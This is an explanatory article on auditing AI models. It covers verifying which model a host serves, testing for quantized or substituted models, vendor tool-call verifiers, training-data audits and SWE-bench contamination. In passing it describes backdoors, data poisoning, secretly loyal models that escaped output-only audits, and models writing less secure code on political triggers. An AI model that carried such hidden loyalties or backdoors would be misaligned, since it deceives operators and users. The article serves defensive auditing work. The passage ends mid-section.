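# Checking whether an AI model can be trusted: data audits, adversarial tests, reference models and independent validation

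## What a check on an AI model can establish

Checking an AI model means gathering evidence about what the model is, how its developer made it and how it behaves, so that someone else can decide whether to rely on it. A programmer can read an ordinary program line by line, but a large AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automatic process, and nobody can yet predict from those numbers everything the model will do. Buyers, regulators and researchers therefore have to use indirect, partial checks. They confirm which model they have, examine the data it learned from, test it under pressure, compare it with a model they already accept, and see whether independent testers get the same results.

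Most of the people who need these checks did not train the model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on their investigation of American companies that build on Chinese models. According to the report, companies choose these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, as the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only because an independent developer identified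 the base model.

The chairs' report argues for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, but the difficulty it describes can arise with a developer in any country. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. One of the report's five findings is that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A firm that rents an American model over the internet has a similar problem, because most of what it knows about the model is what the seller chose to disclose.

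### How a model is made, and how users reach it

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer starts with more or less random weights and runs a huge collection of examples, the training data, through the model. After each batch of examples, a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. A language model usually predicts the next word or fragment of a word.

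Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own support calls so that it summarises them in the form staff expect. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. The House chairs report that anyone who has the weights of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A test result therefore applies to the particular set of weights tested, and may not hold for other versions with the same name.

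Users either download a model's weights and run it on machines they control, or send inputs to a company's servers through a website or programming interface (API) and receive only the outputs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights users can download, from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data.

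This second group uses a system built around a model, with filters, standing instructions and rules that route each request. The company can change any of these parts without changing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a relaxed filter or a new routing rule can materially change how easily people misuse the system or how often it fails. A downloaded copy stays the same until its user changes it, but it comes without the filters that the developer runs on its own servers.

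### Five claims, and the faults that would make them false

The word "trustworthy" covers several claims about a model, so nobody can test for trustworthiness as such. Each of the claims below can be true while the others are false, and each can fail in its own ways.

| Claim | Faults that would make it false |
|---|---|
| This is the model promised | Model substitution; an undisclosed base model; a software error that serves the wrong version |
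| Its developer trained it on the data declared | Undeclared sources; contaminated data; poisoned data |
| It behaves acceptably in the intended use | Software errors; harmful or unreliable responses; missing or broken safeguards |
| It has no hidden behaviour | A backdoor; a hidden loyalty to some party; an accidental tendency that ordinary use does not bring out |
| Its advertised results are real | Inflated claims, through selective reporting, leaked test questions or tests of a different configuration |

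Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one promised. It need not involve fraud. According to Brundage and colleagues, one everyday obstacle for evaluators is that some providers swap in a weaker model without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded. Sometimes the replacement is a "quantized" copy of the promised model, which stores the weights at lower precision to reduce computation. The customer still sees the same model name, but the answers may be slightly worse.

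The claim about data can fail by accident or by design. Contamination means that the training data includes material that should not be there, such as questions from a test that the developer later uses to measure the model. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds examples to the training data to give the model an unwanted behaviour, and a small number of documents can be enough. A buyer cannot check the claim about data for most open-weight models, because the developer has not released the training data.

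Acceptable behaviour is the easiest of the five to test, but probably also the easiest to test badly, because what counts as acceptable depends on the setting. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still enable harm once a company embeds it in an agent that takes many actions in sequence over a long period. Tests of the model alone will not show whether it enables harm as part of such an agent.

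Hidden behaviour is any tendency, planted or accidental, that a model does not show or disclose in ordinary use. A backdoor is planted hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called its trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. The House report includes a possible backdoor. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. These topics work like a trigger, but the finding alone doesn't show whether anyone intended the effect, and the damage to a company that ships the code is the same either way.

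A hidden loyalty is broader than a single trigger and response. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. Researchers have already trained small-scale versions into open-weight models, and audits that examined only outputs failed to detect them. The nearest case in a deployed product was xAI's Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

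Advertised results can mislead even when every number is accurate. A developer may publish only its best runs, or test one configuration and sell another. It may be tempted to make a model look more capable on a coding benchmark but less capable on a test of dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention developers who report results only with the safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

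Each check tests a separate claim, so a model can pass one and fail another. For example, if a developer plants a backdoor before release, a buyer can correctly confirm that the downloaded file is identical to the one the developer published, even though it contains the backdoor.

### Why the result is evidence and not proof

The main obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-word messages, and models accept messages thousands of times longer. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but a trigger can be gibberish too. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot cover this many inputs efficiently, so what an evaluation finds depends heavily on which prompts and techniques the evaluator uses.

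A single reproducible failure refutes the claim that a model never fails in that way, but a thousand clean responses do not establish it. Brundage and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. If the experts get in easily, the defences are poor, but if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Likewise, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

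*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in a certain class of networks, a trainer can plant backdoors that no inspection can reliably detect, even with access to all the weights.

Financial auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are sound, but much of the public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid that misunderstanding by stating how much confidence each audit supports. They propose four levels of assurance, and even the most demanding, which they considered infeasible in January 2026, offers no absolute guarantee. At the lowest level, a well-formed conclusion might be that evaluators found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This gives the time spent,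 the access and the ability in question. A conclusion like this also goes out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the system.

### What the checker can reach

How strong the evidence can be depends a good deal on access, which comes in four levels.

With black-box access, a checker can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see its weights or training data. This is enough to catch glaring failures and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but Charnock and colleagues describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors. Some developers also give a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. This is usually called grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues count a view of the model's written reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box,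 so a reader of an audit should look for the list of what the auditors saw.

A checker with access to the weights can also run the model without limits on the number of queries, record its internal activity, compare its weights with those of a related model, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that prompting alone does not reach. Charnock and colleagues write that such techniques can uncover dangerous abilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, so Airbnb could, in principle, examine its copy of Qwen more deeply than most outside evaluators have been able to examine a leading American model.

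An evaluator with access to the training data can search it directly for poisoned or undeclared material instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues set out a scale of how much developers can disclose about their data. At the low end, an evaluator gets a list of excluded topics and sources and has to take the developer's word for it. At the high end, the evaluator can run controlled searches on the datasets themselves.

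Records of the training run connect the data to the finished model. They include the settings, the logs, the amount of computing used and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Without these records, a checker who has a dataset and a set of weights has no direct way to tell whether training on that dataset produced those weights.

One level of access does not necessarily include the levels below it. Someone who downloads a model has the weights but not the data or the records, and a regulator might obtain the records without the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, groups the weights, data and training pipeline together, but its setting is a company examining its own model. Outsiders rarely get all three. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that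 evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training.

Access has widened unevenly since then. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In November, OpenAI agreed to have six people from the evaluator Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR judged the programme much more restrictive than that in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

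### How to measure a check

A check can miss a fault or report one that does not exist. Its detection rate is the share of faulty models or examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of sound ones that it flags. To measure these rates, researchers need models that they already know to be faulty or sound, and they usually plant the faults themselves.

Suppose a laboratory plants backdoors in 50 models, leaves another 150 alone, and runs a check on all 200. The check flags 40 of the backdoored models and 6 of the others. Its detection rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 6/150, or 4%. The ten backdoored models that passed are false negatives.

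A check's detection rate and false-alarm rate aren't much use without each other. A check that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Many checks produce a score, and the person running the check chooses the threshold at which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more sound models. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. It makes sense for a hospital choosing a model for drug dosing to reject several good candidates to avoid one bad one, but probably not for a firm that wants help with marketing copy.

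The rates also may not hold outside the experiment that produced them. An attacker who knows how the check works may design a backdoor to avoid it, and the 80% detection rate could then fall close to zero. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are. In the example, 40 of the 46 alarms were correct, but the laboratory had put a backdoor in a quarter of the models. If only one model in a thousand had one, the same check would raise about fifty false alarms for every real backdoor it caught, which is one reason to combine several checks before acting on an alarm.

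## Confirming which model is being tested

A test result applies only to the model tested, so checking starts with confirming which model that is. Otherwise, a checker may spend weeks testing an altered copy, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake. Published research has the same problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that benchmark projects such as HELM test models through third-party services, so a host's cost-cutting can lower a model's score even when its developer did nothing wrong.

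How to confirm a model's identity depends on whether the checker has the model's files or only a connection to someone else's server.

### Downloaded weights

A user can check a downloaded model's files with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The developer publishes the hash of each file, and the user recomputes it from the downloaded copy. If the two match, the copy is identical to the file the developer hashed.

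An attacker who can replace the weights on a download site can often replace the published hash as well. To guard against this, the developer can sign the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the digital signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for altered files. The user still has to get the genuine public key from a source other than the suspect site, and the signature can't be trusted if someone has stolen the private key.

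The signed list should cover the tokenizer and any chat template as well as the weights. The tokenizer splits text into the units (tokens) that a language model processes. A chat template, which usually comes with the model, arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Changing either one can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

Hashes and signatures show where the files came from and that nobody changed them on the way, but they don't show that the model behaves well. A mismatch also doesn't reveal what changed, because the hash changes completely whether someone altered one number or swapped in another model. Finding out takes model diffing, which compares the two versions' behaviour or internal workings.

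### Remote services

A customer of a remote service has no model file to hash. The host could send the correct hash with every answer, but the customer couldn't tell whether the file with that hash had produced the answer. But the customer can compare the service's answers with those of a copy of the model known to be genuine.

Comparing a service's answers one at a time with those of a known copy of the model doesn't work. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in hardware and software can change the output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to various services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those of their own local copies.

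Gao and colleagues therefore compare whole collections of answers, in a procedure they call model equality testing:

1. Collect answers from both sides. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, this gives 250 from the reference weights and 250 from the service, at the same settings.
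2. Measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Average these counts over pairs of reference answers (R), pairs of service answers (S) and mixed pairs with one answer from each side (M). The distance between the two collections is R + S − 2M.
4. Find out what distance chance alone would produce. Pool the 500 answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "service", and compute the distance again. Do this perhaps a thousand times.

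Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference answers agree at 4 positions on average, two service answers at 6, and a mixed pair at 3.5. The distance is 4 + 6 − 2 × 3.5 = 3. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 3 or more, a distance this large would rarely arise by chance, so the checker concludes that the service's answers come from a different distribution. If the checker raises an alarm only when fewer than 5% of shuffles reach the observed distance, the false positive rate is about 5%.

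The power of such a test is its detection rate. Against models with quantized weights or watermarked output (text carrying a hidden statistical pattern), Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten samples per prompt. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every complete swap of one model for another except some between closely related Llama models, where power was about 75%. It could also detect fine-tuning on material unrelated to the prompts. After a Llama model was briefly trained on computer code, the test flagged its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time.

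Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service sold access to one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Since many hosts run models at 16-bit precision, a service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Anyone with the reference weights could have run each audit for less than a dollar.

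These figures describe the market in 2024. A failed test did not show why the answers differed or whether the customer was worse off. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

The method also needs a reference. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, so they can at best compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but not whether customers were getting the promised model in the first place.

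### Partial substitution and false alarms

Cai and colleagues examined how well the test works when a host tries to evade it. A host can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In their experiments with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the test's power fell to roughly 5% when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. The false positive rate was also 5%, so the test flagged the cheating host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. On smaller models, the test rarely detected the 8-bit copy even when that copy answered every request.

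A host can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help against a determined host, who can add a hidden instruction to give a different name. The test can also raise false alarms. Cai and colleagues note that the distance can be large between two genuine copies of the same model if the hosts use different serving software, the programs that load a model and handle requests to it.

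The probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens are stronger evidence of its identity than the text it produces, and Cai and colleagues found them the best software evidence available. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, though, and the values vary slightly with hardware and software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to be harder for the service to recognise. It uses ordinary user prompts and sends each to the service only once. The checker then generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model. All 101 answers are scored by where their tokens ranked in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. Across a hundred prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly,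 and a cluster at one end is evidence of a different model.

To account for partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's statistical power over every substitution rate from none to all. Against a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, their test averaged 0.39 and the older one 0.21. Against 4-bit copies of a small Llama model, the two tests performed almost equally, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

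The new rank-based test avoided one false alarm. Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. The older test compared texts position by position, so it flagged the service in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test had rarely flagged it even with the space missing.

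Hosts can differ honestly in many ways besides a missing space. They choose their own temperatures, add standing instructions and apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself, often without documenting any of this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by a group at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for such choices. The test is based on the observation that a host's settings shift all of its answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd for the claimed model.

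The test first scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, relative to what that model would normally produce. It then finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the shift due to settings. Finally, it counts the odd answers, meaning those that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The checker sets the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the one that produces the most odd answers. In one set of experiments, a service failed if more than 7 of its 200 answers were odd.

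Across 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also set the thresholds of the two earlier tests to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, which is a stricter standard than the one originally used to evaluate them. Both then had zero power against 10% substitution.

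API-TAIL also misses some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, power on long answers never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to it. Copies with 4-bit weights passed almost every audit that used short answers. The "honest" endpoints may not all have been honest, since Mei and colleagues classified them from the hosts' own documentation and a brief test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting.

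Part of the disagreement between these tests is about what counts as the same model. A customer who bought "Qwen3.8-27B" may accept a repetition penalty but object to 4-bit weights, while a host could argue that both are ordinary engineering. A checker has to decide which differences are acceptable before choosing a threshold. The more differences the checker accepts, the easier it is for a dishonest host to hide a substitution among them.

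A cooperative host can offer better evidence. Some recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area in which the hardware can certify the code and weights it is running. The customer can compare that statement with known hashes, roughly as one would check a downloaded file. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by only about 3%. The customer must trust the hardware maker, and the host must agree to install the system and open it to checks. In some networks of model hosts, the hosts check one another instead.

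### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

A developer that releases its weights has reason to check the companies that host them, since users tend to blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received many complaints about how its K2 model handled tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from a model for other software to do something, such as search the web or look up an order. Agents depend on these calls, and one bad call can spoil every later step.

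Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which later became part of the Kimi Vendor Verifier, sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's official service. It records whether the model calls a tool in response to each request, then scores each host's decisions against the official service's using F1, a measure of agreement.

Suppose the reference calls a tool on 1,300 of the 4,000 requests, the host calls one on 1,250, and both call one on the same 1,100.

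- Precision is the share of the host's calls that the reference also made: 1,100 / 1,250 = 0.88.
- Recall is the share of the reference's calls that the host also made: 1,100 / 1,300 ≈ 0.85.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 1,100 / (1,250 + 1,300) ≈ 0.86.

Whether 0.86 is a good score depends on how consistent the reference is from run to run, which the formula leaves out. Many requests are borderline, and the same model with the same settings will call a tool on one run and answer directly on the next. Moonshot ran its official service several times and scored the repeat runs too. The average was 84% for the September 2025 version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering. Moonshot set the minimum acceptable scores slightly lower, at 80% and 73%. Without the repeat runs, a customer might have expected a score near 100% and rejected every host,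 including Moonshot.

The verifier also measures how many of a host's tool calls have the required format, and the two measures can disagree. These are some of the results for the September version, from tests in November 2025:

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
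| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Together's copy called tools at about the right times but often wrote malformed calls, while Groq's wrote perfect calls at the wrong times. A customer who looked at only one column would have missed one of these problems.

Results close to the threshold deserve less weight. On K2 Thinking, NovitaAI scored 72.2%, less than a percentage point below the minimum, and Moonshot published no margin of error. Chutes scored 68.1% and called a tool on 3,657 of the requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service, a result that is much harder to attribute to chance. Moonshot also has a conflict of interest, because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it grades. It has released the testing program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat part of the test.

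The independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader comparison in August 2026. Its index, described in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, gives equal weight to three tests, including one on reading long documents. The company repeats each test to average out chance and reports a host's score as a percentage of the reference result. For two of the models in the first release, the lowest-scoring hosts produced only about half as many output tokens as the reference, which suggests that they were cutting answers short or reducing reasoning. The eleven hosts on Artificial Analysis' page for Kimi K3 (Max), a model released in July 2026, score between 95% and 101%. The scores above 100% suggest that a gap of a point or so may be noise.

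### When the software is at fault

A large mismatch can be accidental, so it does not prove fraud. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who tried to run K2 correctly, using the weights Moonshot had published and vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On the verifier's requests, the official service completed about 1,290 valid tool calls, while the engineer's copy completed 218.

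The engineer found three faults, none of them in the weights:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user.
- vLLM converted empty messages in the conversation history into a list, and Kimi's chat template pasted the list's programming code into the prompt.
- Kimi expects the label of each tool call to follow a fixed pattern. If earlier messages used another pattern, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM then threw away an otherwise valid call.

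After Moonshot's staff corrected the template, the engineer ran the verifier again. F1 was now 83.6%, almost exactly what the official service scores against itself. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but another 318 calls were still invalid, including some in which the model tried to use tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an extra component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. The reference in this test was therefore a model plus the software around it, so a host with the correct weights could still fail to match it.

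The case also shows that matching hashes don't guarantee a model will work as expected. Before the correction, a user could have confirmed that every file, including the chat template, matched Moonshot's originals and still have got fewer than a fifth of the expected tool calls.

There have been other such cases. The programmer Simon Willison reported that in August 2025 Microsoft traced a poor score for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on its Azure service to an old version of vLLM, which ignored the customer's choice of how much reasoning the model should do and used the medium setting for everyone. Moonshot attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark results it investigated to wrong settings for temperature and similar controls. The wider verifier, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced alongside the K2.6 model, therefore first confirms that a host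 enforces the right settings, then tests images, long answers, tool calls and programming. The sequence takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

A checker who finds a mismatch can narrow down the cause by running the reference weights in the same serving software as the host. If the local copy fails in the same way, the software is the more likely cause. Whatever the cause, the customer should not use the service until the problem is fixed.

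### One name, two models

In June 2026, outside testers had trouble working out what they had measured, even though Anthropic was not hiding a substitution. It had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, automatic filters that screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in Anthropic's own applications, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The coding application Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

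Testers scored the replacement answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and the company published a score that combined both models' answers. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of results with the replacement answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but on a set of graduate-level science questions it lowered the score from 93% to 56% and Fable 5's rank from second to 94th.

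Neither science score measures what Fable 5 knows about science or what it could do without its filters. The higher score includes another model's answers, and the lower one mostly reflects how often the filters were triggered. Both scores are still useful to a customer deciding whether to buy the service, because the service includes the filters.

Separating the answers by model only partly solves the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 did all the work and 17.6% where the safeguards diverted some or all of it to Opus 4.8. The filters determined which tasks fell into each group, and the diverted tasks may have been harder. A fair comparison would need both models to attempt the same tasks, which the filters prevented. Anthropic could also change the filters at any time, so anyone trying to repeat the result later would need the date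 and a record of which model produced each answer, as well as the name of the service.

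## Reading the training data

Once checkers know which model they have, they can read the text it was trained on. A backdoor may respond to a phrase that no tester would think to type, but the training examples that planted it usually contain that phrase in readable form. Reading the data can also reveal accidental faults, such as private medical records or benchmark questions.

The obstacle is size. A large model's training data runs to trillions of words, so an audit has to combine automatic searches of the whole collection with close reading of a small part of it:

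1. Obtain an inventory. The developer lists every source, with its origin, size and collection dates, the filters it applied, and the stage of training that used it.
2. Search for known problems. Software can scan everything for exact strings, such as benchmark questions, leaked passwords or passages from an earlier poisoning attempt.
3. Draw a random sample, from each source separately as well as from the whole.
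4. Have a language model grade the sample. It reads each document, scores it on a fixed scale and gives a reason.
5. Investigate whatever scores badly. A person reads the document, finds out how it got into the data and looks for others like it.

The last step often leads back to the second. Suppose the sample includes a forum post containing an odd phrase. Searching the whole collection for that phrase might turn up two hundred more posts, all from accounts opened in the same week. So the sample only has to include one bad document, as long as the reader notices something wrong with it.

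Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, often tens of thousands of examples, so a language model can grade every example. Some auditing agents, which are AI models with tools for investigating other models, read the data as part of a wider audit. In either case, the checker assumes that the developer handed over the data it actually used, which needs separate proof.

### What outsiders can obtain

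A few developers publish their models' training data, weights and code. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models, so anyone can carry out all five steps on them. Its tool OLMoTrace finds long stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This is a quick way to look into a strange answer, but a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from other documents. An answer without a match may still paraphrase something in the data.

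Developers of the leading commercial models don't release their training data, but laws in the European Union and California now require them to publish summaries of it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers must name large public datasets and the websites they scraped most heavily, but not individual documents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, the template came into force for new models on 2 August 2025, with a grace period. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

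The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have their documentation ready.

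California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics that a developer's summary of its training data must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the developer used software-generated (synthetic) data. The law makes no general exception for small companies or open-weight models, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded Chinese model for customers in California would therefore seem to need its own summary, even if it doesn't know what data the base model was trained on.

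xAI has asked the courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. The federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish remains in force in the meantime.

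Either kind of summary covers part of the first step of an audit. The collection dates are probably the most useful part. If a developer stopped collecting data before a benchmark came out, copies of that benchmark can't be in the data, but a benchmark published a year before collection ended may well be. Much of the rest is too broad to check. OpenAI's summary for California covers all its systems together, under headings such as public material, data from partnerships, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A poisoned web page would fall under "public material", and an auditor can't sample that material from the summary.

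### Searching for benchmark questions

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for benchmark questions. A common method is to look for long runs of words, perhaps a dozen or more, that appear in both. Some benchmark creators also put a canary string in their files, a random code that appears nowhere else, so that developers can find and remove copies. Neither method reliably finds translated or reworded questions.

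Searching training data for a benchmark's questions can also miss the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The projects' maintainers had already published a fix for each one. A developer that removed every copy of the benchmark from its training data but kept the projects' code would still have trained its model on the solutions.

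OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's researchers first became suspicious of their own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems they considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. Such knowledge is useful to a programmer, but it means that the score partly measures how well a model remembers a project's history.

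OpenAI could not search its rivals' training data, so it tested what their models could reproduce from memory. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details from three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the official solution, so another model checked the cases that looked worst to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some of the tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's ID number and produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

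This is strong evidence that the three models trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples instead of a count of contaminated tasks. Failing to get the models to recite the text would have been only weak evidence that they hadn't trained on it, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

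The benchmark also had flawed problems, which no search of training data would have revealed. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

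### How few documents are enough

Deliberate poisoning is harder to search for, because the checker doesn't know which words to look for and has to sample documents instead. How many they must read depends on how many poisoned ones an attacker needs. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which one earlier experiment set at 0.1%. For a large model, that would mean a huge number of poisoned documents, and a checker would soon find one.

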